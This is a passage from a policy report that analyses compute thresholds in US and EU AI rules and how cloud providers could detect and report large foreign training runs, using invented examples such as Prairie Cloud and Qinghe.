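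The EU act's introductory notes include in a model's total the computing used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model before release, whereas Order 14110 mentioned only the computing power used to train the model. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

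For clusters, Order 14110 used a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, whatever their owners did with them.

Under the November 2026 rule, chips bound for a foreign data center need an export license if the data center offers restricted-country companies more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the figure refers to the computing power these customers can access, at one data center or across linked ones. A site with 100,000 chips can therefore stay below the threshold if it rents only a few hundred to Chinese companies.

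Order 14110 combined two of these measures for foreign runs. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, a foreign run counted only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and used a cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. Qinghe's run, at 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations, exceeds the first threshold, but its 20,000 H100s have a peak speed of only about 2 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second, a fifth of the second threshold. Prairie Cloud would therefore not have had to report the run under the order's interim definition.

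### Defining a large model by what it can do

The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal covered models that could help hackers and that either met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or had other technical parameters of concern. The order used that term for a large general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks.

Before a run is finished, only the developer can judge what the model will be able to do. It can test partly trained versions and extrapolate from smaller models, though some skills may appear only in the last stages of training. Prairie Cloud has neither the weights nor the test results. The proposal mentions "new insights about the model's capabilities" in its example of a run that becomes reportable partway through, but in that example the American company is training the model itself.

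The department therefore planned to translate the definition into technical conditions, which might include a threshold for the compute used to pre-train the model. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. A provider could estimate that compute from chip-hours without knowing anything about hacking. But a pre-training threshold leaves out later stages, which have become a large part of the work.

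The proposal also defines a training run as any process by which a model learns from data through the use of computing power, which includes fine-tuning. Suppose a company in Jakarta rents one server to fine-tune a published model whose original training exceeded the limit. The company's run adds few operations to that total, so the rules would have to specify whether to count only those or also the original developer's.

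### Converting chips into operations

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, calculated with 16-bit numbers. For a group of H100s at the threshold of the November 2026 rule, the conversion goes as follows:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758 chips.
- 12,000,000 ÷ 16 is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second at peak speed.
- At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
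- A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so they perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year.

That is slightly less than the EU threshold and about a tenth of the one in Order 14110.

A rule that uses computing capacity as a stand-in for the size of a training run needs a time limit. For example, to use one of the Diffusion Rule's license exceptions, a chip buyer had to certify that it would not rent outsiders enough capacity to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This condition had no time limit, so read literally, it ruled out renting even a single H100, which could perform that many operations in about 8,000 years.

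The table shows how long different clusters would need for runs of different sizes. The DeepSeek-V3 column is based on the developer's reported 2.788 million chip-hours, and the other columns on an assumed speed of 40 percent of the 16-bit peak.

| Cluster | DeepSeek-V3 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s (12 million aggregate TPP) | 153 days | 386 days | 10.6 years | 53 years |
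| 2,000 H100s | 58 days | 146 days | 4 years | 20 years |
| 20,000 H100s (Qinghe's cluster) | 6 days | 15 days | 146 days | 2 years |
| 101,000 H100s (10²⁰ FLOP per second) | 1 day | 3 days | 29 days | 145 days |

DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the one in Order 14110, yet V3 was among the best open-weight models when DeepSeek released it. Because 758 H100s are enough for such a run, the November threshold covers some important training that the thresholds based on operations miss.

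At the other end, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A cluster at the November threshold would need half a century to perform that many. Training on this scale requires a cluster at least a hundred times as large, so the government could have set the threshold far higher and still covered these runs. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls the 758-chip equivalent a very small cluster. Its model of Chinese computing power counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as usable for frontier training.

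### Who exceeds 12 million TPP

The low threshold makes more sense as a limit on running models. ChinaTalk notes that it is low enough to cover large deployments of finished models. In early 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that serving V3 and R1 took an average of about 227 eight-chip servers, or roughly 1,800 chips, more than twice the threshold. DeepSeek was then one of the most popular AI services in the world, so a much less popular Chinese chatbot hosted in Malaysia could also exceed the threshold. The rule excludes computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video in an app.

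The threshold of 12 million TPP doesn't depend on how long the customer has access to the chips. A Chinese university that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, although the chips can perform only about 5 × 10²² operations in that time. A company that rents 700 H100s for three years stays below it, but can perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 500 times as many, and could train a model well above the EU threshold.

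It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to compute provided to restricted-country "companies", which suggests a combined total. On that reading, ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would put a data center over the threshold. But National Law Review refers to access for "a company", which suggests a separate limit for each customer. A combined total fits a policy of limiting China's total computing power, while separate limits fit one aimed at large training runs.

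Capacity split between sites still counts together if the data centers are linked. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centers are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites of one cloud company with 500 H100s each would probably count together. A developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated providers and connect them with its own software. The definition leaves open whether those sites are linked, since neither provider linked them.

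The same TPP also represents a different amount of useful capacity on newer chips. By National Law Review's figures, 223 Nvidia B300s exceed the threshold, because each has a TPP of about 54,000, based on its speed with 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, a B300 performs roughly 2.25 quadrillion operations per second, so 223 of them reach only 5 × 10¹⁷, a third less than 758 H100s. A developer that rents B300s instead of H100s therefore reaches the threshold with less useful capacity if it trains with 16-bit numbers, but with up to four times as much if it can train with 4-bit numbers.

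Earlier American figures were higher. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive chips totaling 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s, according to National Law Review. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered such quantities "well below" what is needed to train the most advanced models. In a year, 1,700 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of 10²⁶. The bureau's guidance of May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 7,800 H100s, not counting cooling.

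### Does more compute mean a more capable model?

All these thresholds assume that a model's capabilities depend on the computing power behind it. The best evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The researchers estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. If a developer has ten times as much compute and uses it to increase N and D by the same factor, about 3.2 each, the avoidable part of the error falls by about 30 percent.

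A model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but the formula for this trend does not show how much compute a model needs to acquire the particular abilities a government cares about, such as finding software flaws.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter. Compute is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training starts, and cloud providers can check it from outside. Because large runs are expensive, the filter does not affect most companies. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute to decide which models to examine, then use tests and other evidence to decide what the developer has to do. They do not claim that every model above a threshold is dangerous.

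Hooker (2024), then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds. Smaller models often outperform larger ones. For example, Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion weights, did worse than Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, released seven months later. By the six-FLOP rule, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and the small Llama model about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many. Hooker also notes that developers can improve a finished model with little extra training compute, for example by giving it tools or letting it reason at greater length.

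Her examples show that compute is a poor way to rank two models from different years or developers. They are weaker evidence against using compute as a first filter, because Meta also applied its better methods to a much larger model. The filter fails when a model below the threshold has the ability the government is worried about. How often this happens depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

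Covering a harmless run by mistake does less damage under a reporting rule, where the provider fills in an unnecessary form, than under a licensing rule, where the exporter may lose a sale and the customer may not get its chips. Heim and Koessler's defense therefore supports a reporting duty better than a licensing rule, unless officials reviewing license applications consider more than whether a run exceeds the threshold.

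### Better algorithms and smaller runs

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate continued, performance that took 10²⁶ operations to reach in October 2023, when President Biden signed Order 14110, would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in December 2026. A cluster at the November threshold could perform that many operations in less than five months.

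The estimate is uncertain because Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, the same performance would still require about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the cluster more than a year and a half.

Later work also suggests that small developers benefited less than the average implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models to measure their effects. Those improvements, together with others described in the literature, accounted for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. If this is right, much of the progress helped developers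 who already had large clusters, and a threshold goes out of date more slowly for small runs than the average rate suggests.

A training run that copies an existing ability may also need far less compute than the run that first produced it. ChinaTalk expects China to lag less in model capability than in computing power, because its developers can learn from earlier work, distill American models or steal weights.

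### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, such as mathematical exercises or programming tasks, and a program or another model scores the answers. Training software then makes the steps that led to good answers more likely.

Further training of an existing model can make it much more capable with little extra compute. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 percent of the chip-hours used to train V3. On a difficult 2024 American high-school mathematics competition, V3 solved 39 percent of the problems and R1 solved 80 percent. A threshold based on total operations would barely distinguish the two models.

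Developers have since used much more compute for reinforcement learning. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that this stage had used about as much compute as pre-training. The 2024 proposal suggested that the rule might count only pre-training, which would miss about half the compute in such a run.

A company's largest model is also no longer necessarily its best. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5, because more reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave a better return. It expected later models to be larger again.

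Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a reason to expect the same in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Comparing OpenAI's published charts, he found that developers needed about 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 100 times more computing at the time of use. Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total cost of training. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole run more than five times as expensive. A threshold that counts computing from all stages of training would again cover the models that improve most.

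Reinforcement learning also poses a problem for rules based on a single cluster. Much of the work is generating attempted answers, which many separate groups of chips can do without constantly exchanging data. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-weight model, INTELLECT-2, this way on computers contributed from different places. The November 2026 rule counts chips across linked data centers, so it suits such training better than Order 14110, which applied to a single cluster with a fast internal network.

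### Compute spent when the model is used

Running a finished model, called inference, takes about two operations per active weight for each token. V3 therefore needs about 74 billion operations per token, and a 10,000-token answer takes 7.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which an H100 at peak speed can do in less than a second. Users can often get better answers by using more inference, either by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning or by having it try many times and choosing the most common answer.

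A model's performance can depend on how much compute it uses after training. In December 2024, ARC Prize, an organization that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76 percent of a set of puzzles in a low-compute setting. The same trained model solved 88 percent when it used 172 times as much compute.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that the consequences of additional inference depend on when developers use it. If they use it when customers ask questions, a threshold on training compute is no longer a good guide to what a model can do, because the same model is more capable for a user who can pay more. The most capable uses would be expensive, so fewer people could afford them at first. Stolen or published weights would also be less useful to someone without many chips.

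Developers can also use inference during training, for example by having a model work on problems for a long time and then training the next model to reach the same answers quickly. Ord thinks the effects are harder to predict, since this might only restore the growth of recent years or might let models improve over repeated rounds. A law that includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in its total, like the EU act, would count at least some of this work. Under Order 14110, a developer could have argued that generating the data was not part of training the model.

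The growth of inference strengthens the case for thresholds based on capacity, such as the one in the November 2026 rule, because they also cover companies that only run models others have trained.

### How many models are above each threshold

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. By its estimates, only a few models were above 10²⁶ that year, including Grok 3 and Grok 4.

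No complete public count of training runs above 10²⁶ operations is known for late 2026, partly because the leading American developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. The number has almost certainly grown. OpenAI could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 34 days with 5 percent of the computing capacity it had at the end of 2025.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. It also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will rise every year. An agency with enough staff to examine five models a year would soon have to ignore most reports or raise its threshold.

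The November 2026 rule's threshold applies to customers' access to chips, so there is no corresponding count of models. The ChinaTalk article reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security expects the rule to add about a hundred license applications a year.

### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The United States has regulated computing power by numerical threshold before. In the 1990s, US export rules used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which, like TPP, accounted for both speed and the length of the numbers processed. From January 1996, companies needed a license to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there.

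Ordinary computers caught up with the export limit within a few years. In 1999 Apple advertised its desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as too powerful to export freely. The government raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS that year and, after several more increases, to 190,000 in January 2002. The limit had grown 27-fold in six years, doubling on average about every 15 months.

A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. It also slowed changes to that threshold, because the president had to wait 180 days after telling Congress before he could raise it. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

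The measure also became less useful. In December 2000, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the controls ineffective in its report *Export Controls*. The controls rated individual computers, but a buyer could connect many computers below the limit and get the performance of one above it. Aggregate TPP avoids this problem by adding up the performance of all the chips.

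In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) proposed setting a supercomputer limit above the performance that foreign buyers can get from uncontrolled or non-American sources, and below the performance they need for the uses the government wants to prevent. If the first figure rises above the second, no limit will work.

By this test, 12 million TPP is too low to prevent any particular training run. On paper, Huawei's expected output for 2026 is enough for more than a thousand clusters equivalent to 758 H100s, or for a few runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold can still reduce Chinese companies' total computing power, since they have to replace every rented chip they lose.

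### Keeping a threshold up to date

The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department update the reporting threshold through interpretive rules in the Federal Register "as necessary and appropriate". Such rules are quick because agencies can usually issue them without asking for public comment. They are exempt because they only explain existing duties. A new threshold would determine who has to report, so a provider could argue in court that the department needed to follow the full rulemaking procedure.

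The EU act lets the European Commission change its threshold without a new law. The European Parliament or the member states can block the change within three months, a period they can extend by another three. This process is slower than issuing an interpretive rule, but it gives the new threshold a firmer legal basis.

Some thresholds adjust automatically. The Diffusion Rule, for example, exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so its threshold would rise as open-weight models improved, without a vote or announcement. But officials and companies would have had to agree on which open-weight model was the most powerful.

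Regulators could also define a large run relative to the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the record. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so an agency's workload would stay about the same. Hooker similarly suggests a percentile, such as the top few percent of models released each year. Both methods require regulators to know about all the largest runs, including foreign ones. They also let a model drop out of the group when others overtake it, even though a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a larger one is released.

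A relative threshold therefore suits a government that wants to know who is at the frontier. A government worried about a specific danger would do better to test models for the dangerous ability and use the results to revise the compute figure, which may have to go down as algorithms improve. The supercomputer limits only went up, because the government was mainly trying to exempt ordinary computers.

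The November 2026 rule has no formula for changing its threshold, though companies can still comment on the figure and on the method for adding up sites. At $2 per chip-hour, using 758 H100s for a year costs about $13 million. If computing keeps getting cheaper at its recent pace, that cost will fall to about $3 million in four or five years.

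## What a compute provider can see, and what the law says it knows

Prairie Cloud can use its bills to calculate an upper limit on how much computing its fictional customer Qinghe does, but the bills don't show whether the 20,000 H100s are training a model or answering users' questions. Engineers are getting better at telling the two uses apart from outside. Under export law, however, the issue is what a company knew before it supplied the chips, which can differ from what it could have measured.

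### What the provider's records show

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws on interviews with six commercial providers, describes the information a provider can collect:

| Information | What it shows | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Who appears to be renting | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | An upper limit on the computation | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
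| Power draw, traffic between servers | Roughly what kind of work it is | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, usually at some cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | The kind and amount of work, more precisely | Some providers do | Partly, usually at some cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | What the customer is actually doing | Normally no | Not applicable |

The most reliable records are therefore those of how much compute a customer used, but they overstate the size of any single run. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that developers also run experiments, so a project may use two to four times as much compute as the final training run. The compute billed to Qinghe could exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations even if its largest run used only 3 × 10²⁵.

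### How training differs from other work

A training step consists of making predictions (the forward pass), calculating corrections (the backward pass) and changing the weights (the optimizer update). Chips used to answer users' questions run only the forward pass.

In a large training run, the chips have to exchange their corrections to the model. They use a lot of power while calculating and less while waiting for data, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls with each step, often about once a second. Traffic between the servers rises and falls with each step too, but little data enters or leaves the cluster.

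Inference is less regular. Requests arrive at unpredictable times, and the software continually adds new ones to the group it is processing and removes finished ones. Each request begins with a short burst of arithmetic as the model processes the prompt. The model then produces the answer token by token, which depends more on memory speed. A provider would also see a constant exchange of small messages with the internet.

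Scientific computing can look more like training. In a weather simulation, for example, the chips calculate one time step, exchange results and start the next. But many simulations use 64-bit numbers, which AI rarely uses. Precision is much less useful for separating training from inference, because developers now use low-precision numbers for both, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. The paper suggests watching whether the weights in memory keep changing, but estimates that developing this monitoring could take up to three years.

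Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model spends much of the time generating answers and its weights change only occasionally. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) counts a five-second recording as training only if it contains a complete optimizer update. By that definition, most recordings of a reinforcement learning run might not count as training.

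### Experiments on recognizing training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that detects training from nine measurements Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. It also worked on chip models that were not in its training data.

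When the researchers then tried to disguise training, the classifier still recognized at least 99.6 percent of the disguised work that used several chips. Against the hardest single-chip disguises, designed by someone who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, it was right only 43 to 87 percent of the time. The largest machines in the study had eight chips, so the results may not apply to a cluster the size of Qinghe's.

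The method also requires trustworthy measurements. Prairie Cloud can trust readings it takes itself if Qinghe cannot alter them. A government checking on Prairie Cloud has less reason to trust those readings, because Prairie Cloud could submit old ones from permitted work in place of current ones.

An inspector can avoid this problem with a separate instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The four disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and three of them almost never fooled a classifier trained on other disguises. But the experiment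 used a single chip, and an inspector would need physical access to the machines to install the probes.

A meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows the rhythm of training steps even as the steps speed up and slow down. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases, or about three a day at a site measured around the clock. When a whole day of data was combined, the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise the researchers found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small training tests, a developer using that disguise needed roughly two to almost four times as much compute to get an equally good model.

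These results come from simulated power data in which one job uses 90 percent of the computing power. That is realistic for a site built for one developer but not for a cloud provider with hundreds of tenants. The method also reacts to other work with a regular cycle. It searches for cycles that repeat roughly 0.3 to 1.7 times per second. A model ten times the size of the 70-billion-weight example, trained on the same 10,000 chips with the same amount of text per step, would take about 17 seconds per step, so the method would need a wider search range to detect that cycle.

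*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* also tests whether the electric current matches the work the operator declared. This suits a cloud provider because, if Qinghe says it is running a chatbot, Prairie Cloud only has to decide whether the measurements are consistent with a chatbot, not recognize every possible kind of training.

### What encryption hides

Encryption stops the provider from reading stored files and network traffic, but the provider can still see how large they are and when they move. Chips normally have to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing also protects the data at that stage by processing it in a part of the chip that the machine's owner cannot read. Nvidia has offered this since the H100.

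Confidential computing would hide Qinghe's code, training text and weights from Prairie Cloud, but not how many chips Qinghe uses, for how long, or how much electricity they use. Even without confidential computing, the provider may lose the more detailed measurements, because large customers often rent whole servers and install their own operating systems.

The same technology could let a customer prove something about its work without revealing the rest. The chip can sign a statement about the software it is running, and the provider or a regulator can check that statement. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a developer might use this to show that it ran a required safety test or did not use a particular dataset. No one had fully validated these techniques in commercial use when the paper appeared in 2024.

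### Two proposals for providers

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that providers run "know your customer" (KYC) checks on anyone who uses about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4. A provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If it hadn't finished its checks by the time the customer reached 100 percent, it would have to cut off access. The checks would cover the company, its directors and beneficial owners, the general purpose of the work, and anyone the customer sublets the chips to.

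The provider would report only customers that matched a government list of high-risk characteristics. These could include being on the Commerce Department's Entity List, having unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern, or requesting far more compute than today's best models need. Egan and Heim opposed banning Chinese companies from the cloud altogether because, unlike a chip seller, a cloud provider can end access at any time.

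Both researchers also worked on *Governing Through the Cloud*, which gives providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information about who used how much compute. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether their work matches what they declared. As enforcers, they refuse or withdraw service when a customer breaks the rules. The paper would also apply the scheme to domestic customers and to companies that train on their own chips.

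According to the paper, record keeping and closing accounts are highly feasible, and recognizing large-scale training is likely feasible. A provider would combine a customer's declaration with automatic classification, and ask questions when the two disagree or the classification is uncertain.

If Prairie Cloud stopped Qinghe's run for a day because of a false alarm, 480,000 chip-hours would go unused, worth $960,000 at $2 each. A provider should therefore not cut off a customer based on a classifier's result alone.

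### What banks' experience suggests

Both papers take banks as their model. American banks have to identify their customers and the owners of corporate customers, assess risks, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department.

Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not anything seems wrong, and they must also report transactions they judge suspicious. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal resembles the cash rule, because it would make providers report every large foreign training run. The Cloud Security Act is closer to the rule on suspicious transactions, except that reporting would be voluntary.

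The system is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022. Those figures cover more than reporting, and banks have millions of customers to check. A scheme limited to the largest renters of AI chips would cost far less.

The value of the reports is harder to judge. Financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, 19 institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of the reports. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because the group represents companies that want lighter duties and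 because investigators can search old reports without contacting the bank, but it still suggests that most reports do not help investigators.

Penalties also affect compliance. Regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. It also led to more evasion, as customers split large sums into deposits below $10,000, a practice called structuring. Congress later made structuring a crime.

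Shell companies cause trouble for banks and would for cloud providers too. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal requirement that companies disclose their owners would help. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it, so Prairie Cloud could not count on finding a Delaware company's owners in a federal register.

### Twenty runs among 10,000 customers

As an invented example, suppose American providers have 10,000 large customers, 20 of whom are carrying out training runs that the law requires providers to report. Suppose also that a test for such runs is right 95 percent of the time, both for these 20 customers and for the rest.

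- The test flags 95 percent of the 20 reportable runs, which is 19, and misses one.
- It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,980 customers, which is 499.
- That makes 518 alarms, of which 19, or 3.7 percent, are correct.

Most alarms are false because the customers who could trigger one by mistake far outnumber those who would trigger one correctly. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice if providers report false alarms to a regulator.

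The example also shows why published accuracy figures can mislead. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, where well over half of the runs were training, about 97 percent of the alarms were correct. With the same error rates, their classifier would find nearly all 20 reportable runs among the invented customers but also raise about 305 false alarms, so only about 6 percent of its alarms would be correct.

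A provider can do much better by checking its billing records first. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 customers have rented enough chips for a reportable run, including all 20 who are carrying one out. The provider then needs to test only those 200, and the test gives 19 correct alarms and 9 false ones. A few employees could contact those 28 customers and ask what they are doing.

Repeated testing brings some of the false alarms back. If a provider ran the 95 percent test every week and its errors were independent, an innocent customer would have a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. But the errors would not be independent, because a customer whose simulation resembles training would probably set off the alarm every week, so the provider could investigate once and record the explanation.

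Even if a provider could always tell when a customer was training a model, it would not know which runs to report, because many large customers are American or train models too small to report. The provider also needs chip-hours to estimate the size of the run and identity checks to establish who is behind it.

### When several providers each see part of a run

If Qinghe divides its run equally among five providers, each rents it 4,000 chips for 150 days and sees about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of a 10²⁶ threshold. Qinghe could also use the providers one after another, renting 20,000 chips from each for 30 days and moving the partly trained model from one to the next.

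A customer who splits a training run among five providers is easier to notice when using them in turn than when using them all at once. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends recording how fast a customer computes as well as the total, because a month on 20,000 chips would stand out even if the total stayed below the threshold. When the customer uses all five at once, each provider sees only a fifth of the run's speed and a fifth of its total.

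A regulator could add up reports from all five providers, but only if each provider also reported smaller customers. Detecting a run split five ways would require a threshold of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for these reports. That would cover more companies than a threshold of 10²⁶, but not ordinary small businesses, since each part of Qinghe's run would still cost about $29 million.

The regulator would also have to recognize that the five customers are one. This is simple if Qinghe uses its own name, and much harder if it rents through five companies with different owners on paper. The clues would then include matching dates and regular transfers of large files between the accounts, since the parts of the run have to exchange results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises verifiers to assume that apparently unrelated cloud customers may be working together.

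Providers could compare customers without sharing their customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that shows two parties which entries they have in common. In one version, each provider turns a customer's company registration number x into another number, H(x), and raises it to a secret power. The first provider computes H(x)ᵃ and sends it to the second, which raises that to its own secret power to get H(x)ᵃᵇ. They do the same in the other direction. The results match only when both started with the same customer. As long as both follow the procedure and keep their powers secret, neither can work out the other's remaining entries. But the method finds only exact matches, so it would miss the five front companies.

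American antitrust law may limit such exchanges, because competitors can use customer lists to divide up a market. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance, as it did for sharing information about cyberattacks. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act already protects banks from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering with each other, if they meet its conditions.

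### What counts as knowledge

Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company counts as knowing something if it is aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS's general guidance says an exporter can normally rely on what its customer says unless there is a red flag, such as the customer refusing to say what the goods are for. The exporter then has to inquire, and should hold back the sale if it cannot resolve the concern.

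An alarm from a classifier would rarely amount to knowledge by itself. In the invented example, an alarm means a 3.7 percent chance of a reportable run, which is not a high probability. But the alarm could well be a red flag. A provider that asks the customer about it and gets an evasive answer is in a much worse legal position than before.

The knowledge standard therefore gives providers a reason not to build better detectors, since each alarm could create a duty to investigate. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says companies may not "self-blind" to avoid license requirements. If Prairie Cloud switched off its existing access logs to avoid seeing connections from Beijing, that would look like self-blinding. It is much less clear that the ban would require it to install a probe on every server.

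That policy statement, from May 2025, dealt with chips used to train AI models for companies from restricted countries. A supplier might need a license if it knew both that a cloud provider would use the chips for such training and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The second condition is hard to meet, because a supplier could be certain that Qinghe was training a model and still not know who would use it.

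Separate guidance issued the same day listed red flags for chip sales to data centers. One is that the data center cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers, which suggests the chips may be going elsewhere. Another is that the buyer won't give details about the end user. By contrast, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), now repealed, had a red flag aimed directly at cloud providers.

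### Missing customer checks as knowledge

The November 2026 rule makes it harder for a seller to plead ignorance. It applies if the seller knows that the chips are going to a foreign data center that exceeds the rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP for restricted-country companies. The seller no longer has to know anything about weapons or spies.

Before selling, the exporter must get enough information about how the data center checks its customers, including how it finds out whether they have owners from China or other restricted countries. National Law Review adds that BIS expects the exporter to keep records of these checks. If the data center cannot or will not provide the information, that is a red flag. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the law then presumes the exporter knows of the prohibited use,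 unless it resolves the concern before going ahead.

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that didn't know about a training run had nothing to report, but a data center that doesn't know its customers may be unable to buy chips under the November rule. Sellers such as Nvidia or a server maker therefore have a strong reason to insist on checks that the United States cannot directly impose on a Malaysian company.

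Because the rule also covers customers that train models for restricted-country companies or provide models to them, a data center operator needs to know whom its customers serve. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that operators and their customers may have to rewrite contracts so they can demand this information.

### An honest operator with an unknown customer

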